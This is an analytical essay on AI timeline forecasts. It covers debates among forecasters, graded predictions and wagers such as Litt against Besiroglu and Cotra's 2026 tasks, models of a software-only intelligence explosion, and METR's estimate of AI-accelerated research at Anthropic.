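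The groups disagreed more about what would follow. Sceptics thought that AI would remain unable to do some important tasks, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that firms and governments would be slow to adopt AI. They gave a median 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. This helps explain why the sceptics expected powerful AI this century but its dominance over humans four centuries later. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that the question about dominance did not make clear, for example, whether it covered people who follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully serve them.

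Some of the disagreement about risk was therefore about dates. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of a very bad outcome before 2100 and only about 4% for the following nine centuries. The sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100 and about 32% afterwards. (These medians do not add up exactly to the totals in the table.) But those outcomes included large falls in population and well-being. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the sceptics, even though the groups had similar expectations about powerful AI. They disagreed about whether a powerful AI would develop goals that led it to kill people, and whether it could kill everyone if it did.

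The question about 15% economic growth was closer to a standard timeline question, and every sceptic gave it a lower probability than every concerned participant did. Such growth would not have settled much, though, because ten of the 22 participants thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. Some reasoned that AI must be under control if people could use it so profitably, and others that it must be powerful enough to be dangerous.

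### Erdil and Barnett

In 2025 Epoch AI published a long conversation between two of its researchers, Ege Erdil, who had the longest timelines there, and Matthew Barnett, who had close to the shortest. Barnett had conceded his 2022 bets. They compared estimates of when the economy would grow more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was 30 to 40 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15.

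They agreed that the coming decade was more likely than any later one to bring the change, because compute could not keep growing so quickly afterwards. Both also rejected the idea that AI would transform the economy mainly by supplying brilliant researchers. Most paid work is ordinary, and Erdil argued that ten Napoleons would not help an army ten times as much as one.

They disagreed mainly about how hard it is for AI to acquire agency, the ability to carry out a plan, notice when it is going wrong and adapt. Erdil started from a version of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. He estimated that taking a chess program from ordinary club level to world-champion level had required about 100,000 times as much computing, counting software improvements as extra computing. Human brains do not differ nearly so much in size or energy use, so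 evolution cannot have optimised them for chess. Nearly everyone can handle objects and recover from small mistakes, which suggests that evolution did optimise those skills and that they will be harder for machines to match.

He had plenty of examples from the models of the time. Anthropic's Claude had taken 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, though it could have told a human player what to do. When something unexpected happened in such games, models often concluded that the game was broken. In another test, a password was in one of several numbered files, and the model learned that if any file was empty, all lower-numbered files were empty too. The password therefore had to be in the last file, but even models that reasoned well about mathematics opened files at random.

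Barnett accepted nearly all of this and had seen an AI agent get stuck in similar loops while browsing the web. But he expected developers to fix these problems, as they had fixed earlier ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, models had gone in about a year from little better than guessing to beating the experts who took the test. He also suggested counting the large areas that AI had mastered, which were game-playing, then language, then mathematical reasoning, all within about ten years. If three or four areas remained, they might take another 10 to 15 years.

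Erdil replied that those three advances had coincided with about nine orders of magnitude of growth in compute, or three per advance. He expected only slightly more than three further orders by 2030, which would probably bring one more advance, and that advance might not be agency. Compute growth would then slow. He also doubted that anyone could count the abilities still missing, because researchers tend to notice a missing ability only after AI has acquired the ones they worried about before.

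Barnett thought much of the difference came down to transfer, meaning how far training on one kind of task improves performance on others. Good transfer would let developers teach agency with a modest amount of new data. Erdil thought it more than 80% likely that about a trillion words of recorded planning and execution would be enough to teach agency to the models of 2025, but nobody had such data and he could not estimate the cost of producing it.

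Unlike most people in the collaboration, Erdil named capability results that would greatly change his view: a clear, rapid trend on a trustworthy test of agency, or success at Pokémon games the model had never read about. Later results came fairly close to meeting these conditions, including the Pokémon game on Ajeya Cotra's 2026 list and GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation.

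Erdil had already shortened his timeline before the conversation. In late 2023 he had expected AI companies to need about ten years to reach annual revenue of $30 billion to $100 billion. Three of the companies together passed $30 billion in about two years, and he called his error on revenue more informative than any mathematics score. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in one direction should revise all the way at once. Erdil answered that he had not made enough revisions to show a bias, and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had disappointed him.

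### Where the disagreement comes from

The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that people start with different assumptions about new technology in general. Before studying AI, Erdil would have expected 30% annual growth in about 200 years, and Barnett late this century. Both then moved towards earlier dates, and Erdil thought they might still differ because they had started so far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues found that sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what humans did to less intelligent species. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also gave higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which a disagreement only about AI would not explain. Some of that correlation may arise just because some people tend to give higher numbers than others.

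There is also good evidence that people disagree about how AI's abilities will translate into economic effects. The two groups in the collaboration gave almost identical chances of powerful AI by 2100, but they were 41 percentage points apart on the chance of explosive growth by 2070. The different deadlines explain some of that gap, though the sceptics also stressed slow adoption. Even Barnett was only 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as good as humans at everything would bring growth above 30% a year. Economists can be far more cautious than Barnett or Erdil. Erdil expected AI to make output about 5% higher by 2030 than it would otherwise be, while Daron Acemoglu of MIT had estimated an effect of roughly half a per cent over ten years.

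Definitions cannot account for most of the disagreement these studies found, because participants in the collaboration answered the same questions with the same written terms and still disagreed. Definitions do explain some apparent disputes, since one person can give different dates for different definitions. Barnett's median for the necessary abilities was 10 to 15 years, but for 30% growth it was 20 years or more. He considered "AGI" an unhelpful threshold because AI becomes general gradually and remains better at some things than others. People may also picture AI differently. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they cannot.

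Forecasters do disagree about whether more compute is enough or new ideas are needed, but nobody has measured how much of the gap between their forecasts this explains. Several sceptics in the collaboration thought that AI capable of causing human extinction would need fundamental breakthroughs, while some concerned participants thought that developers could combine or extend existing methods. Erdil's probabilities suggest that this dispute explains only part of his caution. He gave AI about a 15% chance of matching the human brain by 2030, and only 20% to 25% if the compute-based view was basically right. He expected a new method to be necessary, but he also expected more compute to help researchers find it.

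Moral values seem to play a small part in these disagreements, at least those over AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed what prominent optimists and pessimists said on Lex Fridman's podcast and found that they differed mainly over causes and predictions.

Explanations based on personality are still conjecture. Sceptics in the collaboration spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, so the institute suggested that they might be more conscientious. Early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. But the researchers report no personality tests, and the sceptics may have spent longer because they had extra reading to do on a subject that the others already worked on.

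## 2025 and 2026: claims that came too early and a wager conceded early

Sceptics lost most of the recent wagers, partly because of early-settlement bias. This bias favours people who predict that AI will do something by a certain date, because they cannot be proved wrong until the date passes. Several of the best-known optimistic claims reached their deadlines in 2025.

### Four claims past their deadlines

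AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 prominent predictions about AI. By August 2026, five had settled, and four of those were misses.

| Claim | Deadline | Around the deadline | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: deep learning will do better than radiologists | 2021 | The number of US radiologists was growing | A shortage of radiologists in 2025 |
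| Elon Musk, 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | AI was worse at Pokémon than a typical ten-year-old | AI finished Pokémon games in 2026 but still had no documented success at planning a wedding |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Programming agents were spreading quickly | 90–95% of the code at an AI company by January 2026 |
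| Sam Altman, January 2025: AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Programmers used agents heavily, but few other people did | Much wider use from early 2026 |

Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024. But that figure measures employment, and Hinton's forecast was about ability. A program could have read scans better than a radiologist in 2021 without reducing the number of jobs. His advice was wrong either way, because training a radiologist takes years and hospitals that followed it would have had fewer new specialists during a shortage.

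Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, named no test for being smarter than any single human, so his claim is the hardest to grade. Two weeks after his deadline, Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she was "pretty sure" no AI could play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old or organise a child's birthday party. AI systems already knew far more than any person, but a claim about general intelligence has to cover such ordinary tasks too.

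Amodei, the head of Anthropic, did not make clear whose code he meant. He was badly wrong if he meant all code, but only a few months early if he meant code at AI companies. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that covers AI, put the AI-written share at one such company at 90% to 95% in January 2026. It also warned that a high share may not mean faster research, because improvements to AI get harder to find and a company might need all the extra code just to keep its old pace.

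Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected agents to materially change companies' output in 2025. OpenAI released an agent that July and advertised it by showing it book a trip. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), agents of this kind struggled to gain widespread use. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, did much better and was earning more than $500 million a year by September, so Altman was roughly right about one occupation, programming.

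None of the four men gave a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Altman's "may" fits almost any probability. If Musk's "probably" meant 55%, his score would be 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have gotten by answering 50%. If it meant 85%, his score would be 0.72.

AI Forecast Ledger's overall figure, one hit in five, does not measure calibration either. The site picks the loudest predictions, and all five settled ones said that AI would achieve something. Its one hit is the Olympiad gold, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, although he gave that outcome only a 16% chance. If no AI had won gold, the site would presumably have recorded a miss for Yudkowsky, even though he had thought that outcome more likely.

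Anthropic has said that it expects extremely powerful AI, which Amodei has called a "country of geniuses" in a data centre, by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says it expects this prediction to be clearly false by the middle of that year. Redwood's own forecast for early 2027 was that AI would make research engineering in leading companies perhaps twice as fast, and would succeed more often than not at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full working day. Later estimates suggest that AI reached both levels by summer 2026. If so, Redwood's forecast was too cautious by about half a year, although Anthropic's could still turn out to be much further from the truth.

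### AI 2027 as a dated forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a forecast he wrote in 2021, saying that a reader who missed its date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped write *AI 2027*, so the praise is not independent.

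In the story, AI becomes better than human programmers in early 2027. It then automates AI research and is far more capable than people at everything by the end of the year. Many newspapers treated this as a confident prediction for 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median forecasts that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland actually held for AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

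| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

The title matches Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication, 2027 was only the mode, the most likely year. The mode can come well before the median because much of the probability can be spread over many later years. A forecaster could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI is 70% likely to arrive after 2027. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with a new median, which exaggerated how much the forecasters had changed their minds. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

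The AI 2027 scenario is unlikely to come true in full. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the team wrote what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to add details it knew were improbable. For example, he thought the goals the team gave the AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The fair way to score the forecast is to check its numbers one at a time.

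The team did this in February 2026, estimating for each quantity how quickly reality was moving compared with the story. A pace of 50% would mean AI was taking twice as long to reach the same point. The overall pace was about 65%.

The largest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. In the story, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the story. Spending on compute was mostly on schedule, although the team thought no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

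The 65% figure depends on the team's choice to average first within categories such as compute and revenue. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, and counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%. The length of tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, grew at 66% of the pace on the team's published graph, but that graph contained an error, and growth was 104% of the pace on a corrected version. Anyone who relied on the published graph in 2025 would reasonably call this a miss.

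In the story, AI becomes far more capable than people at everything by December 2027, 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would take 49 months, until mid-2029. The team also expected growth in compute to slow, so it put the date a year later, in mid-2030.

Most of the story's descriptions held up, but some were easy to get right. The team acknowledged that a passage on how companies train models to follow written rules was already true when it was published. The story overstated the leading company's lead over its competitors, putting it at three to nine months when the team estimated zero to two. One reader complained that the grading never named the leader, and doubted that any company was ahead in every area.

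In summer 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90% of the story's. The two grades are not directly comparable, because the second left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that the story had got so wrong. The worst remaining error concerned the share of Americans who named AI as a leading problem, which had not risen as the story predicted. The Chinese government had also not merged the country's AI projects, which it does in the story by mid-2026. The team still thought the story was roughly on track, and a pace of 75% would bring full automation of programming in mid-2027.

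### Why timelines lengthened and then shortened

Like Kokotajlo and Lifland, the forecasters on Metaculus moved their dates back during 2025. At the start of the year, they expected general AI in July 2031. By the time 80,000 Hours recorded its review of the year in January 2026, they expected it in November 2033.

The early optimism came from OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first reasoning models. OpenAI had trained them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Many people hoped the skills would carry over to messier work, such as organising an event, but by the middle of the year it was clear that they mostly had not.

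The gains also looked hard to repeat. 80,000 Hours, relying on an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to giving models longer to think. A company can easily go from no thinking time to a minute per question, but there are not enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. Ord also estimated that reinforcement learning might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training, because a model may write hundreds of pages on a problem and learn only whether the final answer was right. 80,000 Hours later noted that Ord had little data for that estimate, and that researchers at Epoch AI had found the cost of a given level of ability falling by a factor of five to ten each year.

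Two further changes came from the forecasters' own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland's first model had not properly allowed for AI research becoming harder as people use up the easy ideas, and correcting this added one or two years. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, whereas the AI Futures Project had assumed that AI was already making programmers faster by then. AI Futures Project (2026) explained to a reader that this made the story's figures for AI's effect on research look worse, even though AI had made clear progress during the year.

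Opinion reversed within weeks of the review. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day in February 2026, and both models were much better at long programming tasks. Claude Code had become popular over the winter, including among non-programmers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI.

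80,000 Hours doubted that the technology had started improving faster. It suggested instead that models had improved steadily until they were useful enough for ordinary workplaces, and that many people then adopted them at once. If so, the people who lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them in 2026 were watching much the same trend, and part of each shift was a change of mood.

The AI Futures Project's summer update relied more on how much AI speeds up programming. Its simplest model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles at a steady rate, where *u* is the factor by which AI multiplies a programmer's output. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2 at the time, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would need a *u* of about 20. So *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months and leads to spring 2028.

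The model's weak point is the current value of *u*. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in April 2026, and a doubling time of about three and a half months fits their surveys. With those figures, the model gives a wait of nine months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a later METR study, gives a wait of 44 months with his doubling time. People who use the tools often overestimate how much time they save, while METR thought its own result was too low because AI enthusiasts were less willing to take part. The model therefore allows dates from early 2027 to early 2030, depending on whose measurements are right.

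The team also changed its question in the summer, when its forecasts began to assume that companies would develop AI as fast as technically possible, with no government slowing them down. Some of its earlier forecasts had not assumed this, so the new assumption could explain part of any later shift towards earlier dates.

### Litt against Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked inflated claims about AI on social media. In the discussion that followed, Tamay Besiroglu, who had conceded his 2022 wager against fast progress, proposed a bet in which he took the optimistic side. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750.

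Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, set out the terms and later clarified them with Litt:

- By March 2030 the best AI models must be able to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals.
- The AI must do new research by itself, without detailed mathematical guidance.
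- It may use $100,000 of compute per paper, a rough estimate of what a top mathematician's paper costs.
- It must be able to do this repeatedly, although one exceptional result, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, would be enough.
- Litt decides who has won, and meant to favour Besiroglu in an unclear case.

The odds imply a 25% probability. Litt had said that AI would probably do high-quality research within a couple of decades. If he meant an even chance within 20 years, and the chance was the same each year, he would have put the probability of it happening by 2030 at about 16%. At that probability he could expect to gain about $90 from the bet, so the odds he offered were consistent with his prediction.

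He gave his reasons in an interview with Epoch AI before he changed his mind. He thought the hardest problems AI could solve were at the level of a school contest, and that in his own field, algebraic geometry, models mostly looked for a proof in the literature and added a step or two. He estimated that AI raised mathematicians' productivity by no more than a percent or two. The main obstacle, he thought, was that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. But he expected AI to settle some mildly interesting conjectures within a year.

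In February 2026 Litt wrote that he now expected to lose his bet, having gradually revised his view over the previous year. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes his statement. Stronger evidence came in May, when OpenAI published an AI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, said he would recommend the disproof to the *Annals* without hesitation.

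On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, on problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main question for at least ten years. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, notes that each result cost less than $2,000, but that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had tried without success. That number matters to the bet if the $100,000 limit covers failed attempts too. OpenAI could then have failed 49 times for each success and still have met the limit. A trader on Manifold had asked whether failed attempts count, and neither Litt nor Besiroglu seems to have settled the question.

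Litt conceded within days, 43 months before the deadline. He told Be Giant that the event "still has not happened" but that he expected it very soon. A stricter opponent could have waited, because the result that impressed Gowers was in geometry and the bet was about number theory. Litt also thought AI's best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

He had made two mistakes. The first was to underestimate how quickly the models would improve. In early 2025 they knew more mathematics than any person but were not doing the excellent research that a person with that knowledge would do, so he concluded that they lacked some other ability. They acquired the missing abilities more easily than he expected. The second was to assume that AI would need all the skills a human mathematician uses. Models still lack many of them, he said, but are strong enough in other ways to do without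 them.

This also answers an argument by a trader on Besiroglu's market. The *Annals* publishes about 40 papers a year, so at $100,000 each an AI could match its output for $4 million, or produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. The trader concluded that a win for Besiroglu would mean that runaway progress had begun. The calculation assumes, as Litt had, that an AI able to write one such paper can write any of them. Another trader thought that only some parts of mathematics are like chess, where machines do very well, and gave AI more than a 70% chance of competing with mathematicians by the deadline but less than a 35% chance of dominating them. That forecast was closer to what happened by August.

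Litt (2026) describes another limit in *The End of Mathematics*, an essay he posted the following week. A long list of results could overstate how much mathematics AI had mastered, because different companies' models tended to solve the same problems. Three groups found very similar proofs of the same conjecture at almost the same time, and two of them said that AI had found theirs. Some of the results also completed a problem after other people had recently done deep work on it.

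On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. The terms of the bet named this theorem as sufficient, provided the AI worked autonomously and within its budget. If the bet had still been open, Litt would have had to decide how much Alpöge had contributed. But insisting on the point would have been odd, since the result went so far beyond an ordinary *Annals* paper.

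Like Litt, other forecasters were slow to see the proof coming. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky said that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Armstrong and Sotala had chosen this theorem in 2012 as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. They were right that forecasters could not date it, though the forecast turned out to be nine years too late.

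### Ten predictions for 2026

Unlike the company leaders, Cotra attached probabilities to her claims about 2026. Her ten tasks covered five areas, with two tasks in each. The table gives her verdict on each task as of 13 August, from *Hurtling through 2026* on Planned Obsolescence.

| Area | Given about 80% | August verdict | Given about 20% | August verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | Not done |
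| Organising | A child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | A film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Possible by December |
| Making games | A simple visual novel with two hours of play | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure or an outstanding visual novel | Not done |
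| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | A paper fit for a top journal | Arguably done |

Some of these verdicts have stronger evidence than others. Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad. Anthropic's Fable model finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, which Cotra thought was not far from a ten-year-old's time. The evidence on the visual novel is weaker, because the games sold as AI-made probably involved more human work than a single paragraph of instructions. On Slay the Spire 2, AI agents won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher. Cotra's January wording did not limit the human player's practice. In August she described the target as a top player with 50 hours' practice, but AI missed this easier target too.

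Cotra used Fable and OpenAI's Sol for much of the research, then made the final decisions herself. Fable was the more generous grader. It rated it probable that an AI had organised a party somewhere without anyone publicising it, and at first it counted the four-minute film as done. Cotra sided with Sol on the party because she could find no example, although AI seemed to have the skills.

Three of the five likelier tasks (60%) were done, and so was one of the five harder ones (20%), if the mathematics paper counts. The first figure is below her stated 80%, but the year was not over, and both results roughly match what her probabilities imply for mid-August.

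Cotra thought AI was well ahead of her predictions in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and about on schedule in organising and video. She had also predicted that by the end of the year AI would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours, which already looked clearly too low by early March. Her forecasts for 2025 had instead been too high on nearly every benchmark. The tasks may also make AI look more capable than it is, since she chose them partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

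Cotra thought the prediction about the mathematics paper had come true in spirit, because AI had proved results good enough for a top journal. However, AI still wrote so poorly that she thought the prediction might not come true literally by December.

If the four-minute film arrives in time, the paper counts and nothing else changes, Cotra will finish with four of the five tasks she put at 80% and one of the five she put at 20%, exactly as her probabilities implied. A less discriminating forecaster, whose correct probabilities were 65% and 35%, could easily get the same record. If the ten tasks were independent, that record would be only 1.7 times as likely under Cotra's probabilities as under the other forecaster's, or about 0.8 bits of evidence.

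## Late 2026: computing power against algorithms in automated AI research

In their November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil told Daniel Kokotajlo that they disagreed mainly over how much each believed in a "software-only singularity" (transcript in Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). In this scenario, also called a software-only intelligence explosion, AI finds better methods for building AI, the improved AI finds still better methods, and progress speeds up even without more chips. Erdil said that in an extreme case, ten years of progress might take six months.

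When Cotra and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, Cotra based her forecasts on compute, while Yudkowsky thought progress depended on ideas no one had yet had. By late 2026, AI systems were doing part of the work of finding ideas, and the argument had shifted to whether they could keep finding them without more compute.

### A loop on fixed chips

Suppose a company has a fixed number of chips, and AI can do all of its research. The automated researchers running on those chips discover a method that gets the same results from half the compute, so the company can now run twice as many of them. They look for the next doubling of efficiency, which is harder to find because the easy ideas have already been used.

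Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder further efficiency gains become. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much effort as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, so the waiting time changes by a factor of 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2. This factor is below 1, meaning each doubling comes sooner than the last, only if *r* is greater than 1.

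In the table, the first doubling takes six months in both loops.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months needed if *r* = 2 | Months needed if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 48 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 96 |
| Total | 16.9 | 186 |

At *r* = 0.5 the loop keeps slowing, and the fifth doubling alone takes eight years. At *r* = 2 each doubling takes so much less time than the last that any number of them would fit into 20.5 months. That is impossible in practice because software can only get so efficient, and *r* would presumably fall as methods approached that limit. The explosion therefore requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time, and Erdil described the loop as one that runs for many orders of magnitude before it fizzles.

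Epoch AI measured a threefold yearly rate of algorithmic progress up to 2025. At that rate, ten years would bring about 16 doublings. In the fast loop, the first six doublings take 18 months and the other ten take two and a half months.

### Experiments need chips too

The example assumes that doubling the workforce doubles the research. But testing an idea for training models usually requires training one, which takes chips. A company that fills its data centre with automated researchers may have no chips left for their experiments.

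In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as chips. At zero, the two are needed in fixed proportions, so extra researchers don't help once all the chips are in use. At 1, extra researchers always help, but by less and less. Above 1, enough researchers can make up for any shortage of chips.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments and gives them equal weight. Research output then grows with the square root of each, so doubling the workforce on fixed chips raises output by only 41%. Under that assumption, the loop speeds up only if *r* is above 2. The fast loop in the table has an *r* of exactly 2, so every doubling takes six months, and 16 doublings take eight years instead of 20 months.

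If the elasticity is zero and automated researchers already have more ideas than the chips can test, adding more of them changes nothing, and the waits in the fast loop lengthen from 6 months to 8.5 and then 12. Thomas Kwa, whose modelling other people at METR dispute, prompted a discussion on LessWrong of the same kind of limit in programming. If programmers spend half their time on work other than coding, and the two kinds of work must go together in fixed proportions, even infinitely fast coding would only double their code output. If a company's code output rises much more than that, either the limit is not strict or the extra code is worth less. One contributor suspected that the extra code is worth less, since AI had made product ideas easier to test while good ones turned up about as often as before.

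Both elasticities are assumptions, and Cotra calls her model very simple. But the choice between them matters, because the same *r* gives an explosion under one and a slowdown under the other.

People who expect an explosion can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, the same chips can test twice as many ideas on models of that ability. The supply of experiments then grows along with the workforce, and the condition goes back to *r* > 1. This argument works if small experiments reliably predict results at full size, and their record is mixed. An automated researcher with few chips would have noticed the transformer's advantage, but not the error in OpenAI's 2020 recipe for dividing compute between model size and data.

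### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, which sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

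The public estimate uses Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

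METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

That last finding bears on the compute argument, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and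 that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

Forecasters had expected less. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research as having predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and adds that METR's own team had not expected much either. The results of public models alone could still support their view, because they can be read as a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos arrived, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

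Public models have since kept improving at that pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the public index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so the next estimate may be less certain than this one.

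Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where automated research is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed an early-warning version of this threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold itself. Anthropic said in its amended stock-market filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

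### How much faster the researchers must be working

Cotra pointed out that doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than twice the research labour. More labour speeds up only algorithmic progress, which she estimated would have to go about two to three times as fast. She assumed that its speed grows with the square root of research labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour.

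The table applies the same calculation to METR's whole range. The calculation uses the growth rates Epoch AI measured up to 2025, 3.6-fold a year for physical compute and threefold for algorithms, and assumes that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.2× | 1.5× |
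| 1.4× | All developers' models included | 1.9× | 3.5× |
| 1.9× | METR's main estimate | 2.9× | 9× |
| 2.9× | Highest of the alternative analyses | 5.1× | 26× |

An outsider who accepts METR's data can thus believe that AI makes Anthropic's researchers 1.5 times or 26 times as productive. Cotra estimated about a tenfold gain, after allowing for faster research using up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from internal models.

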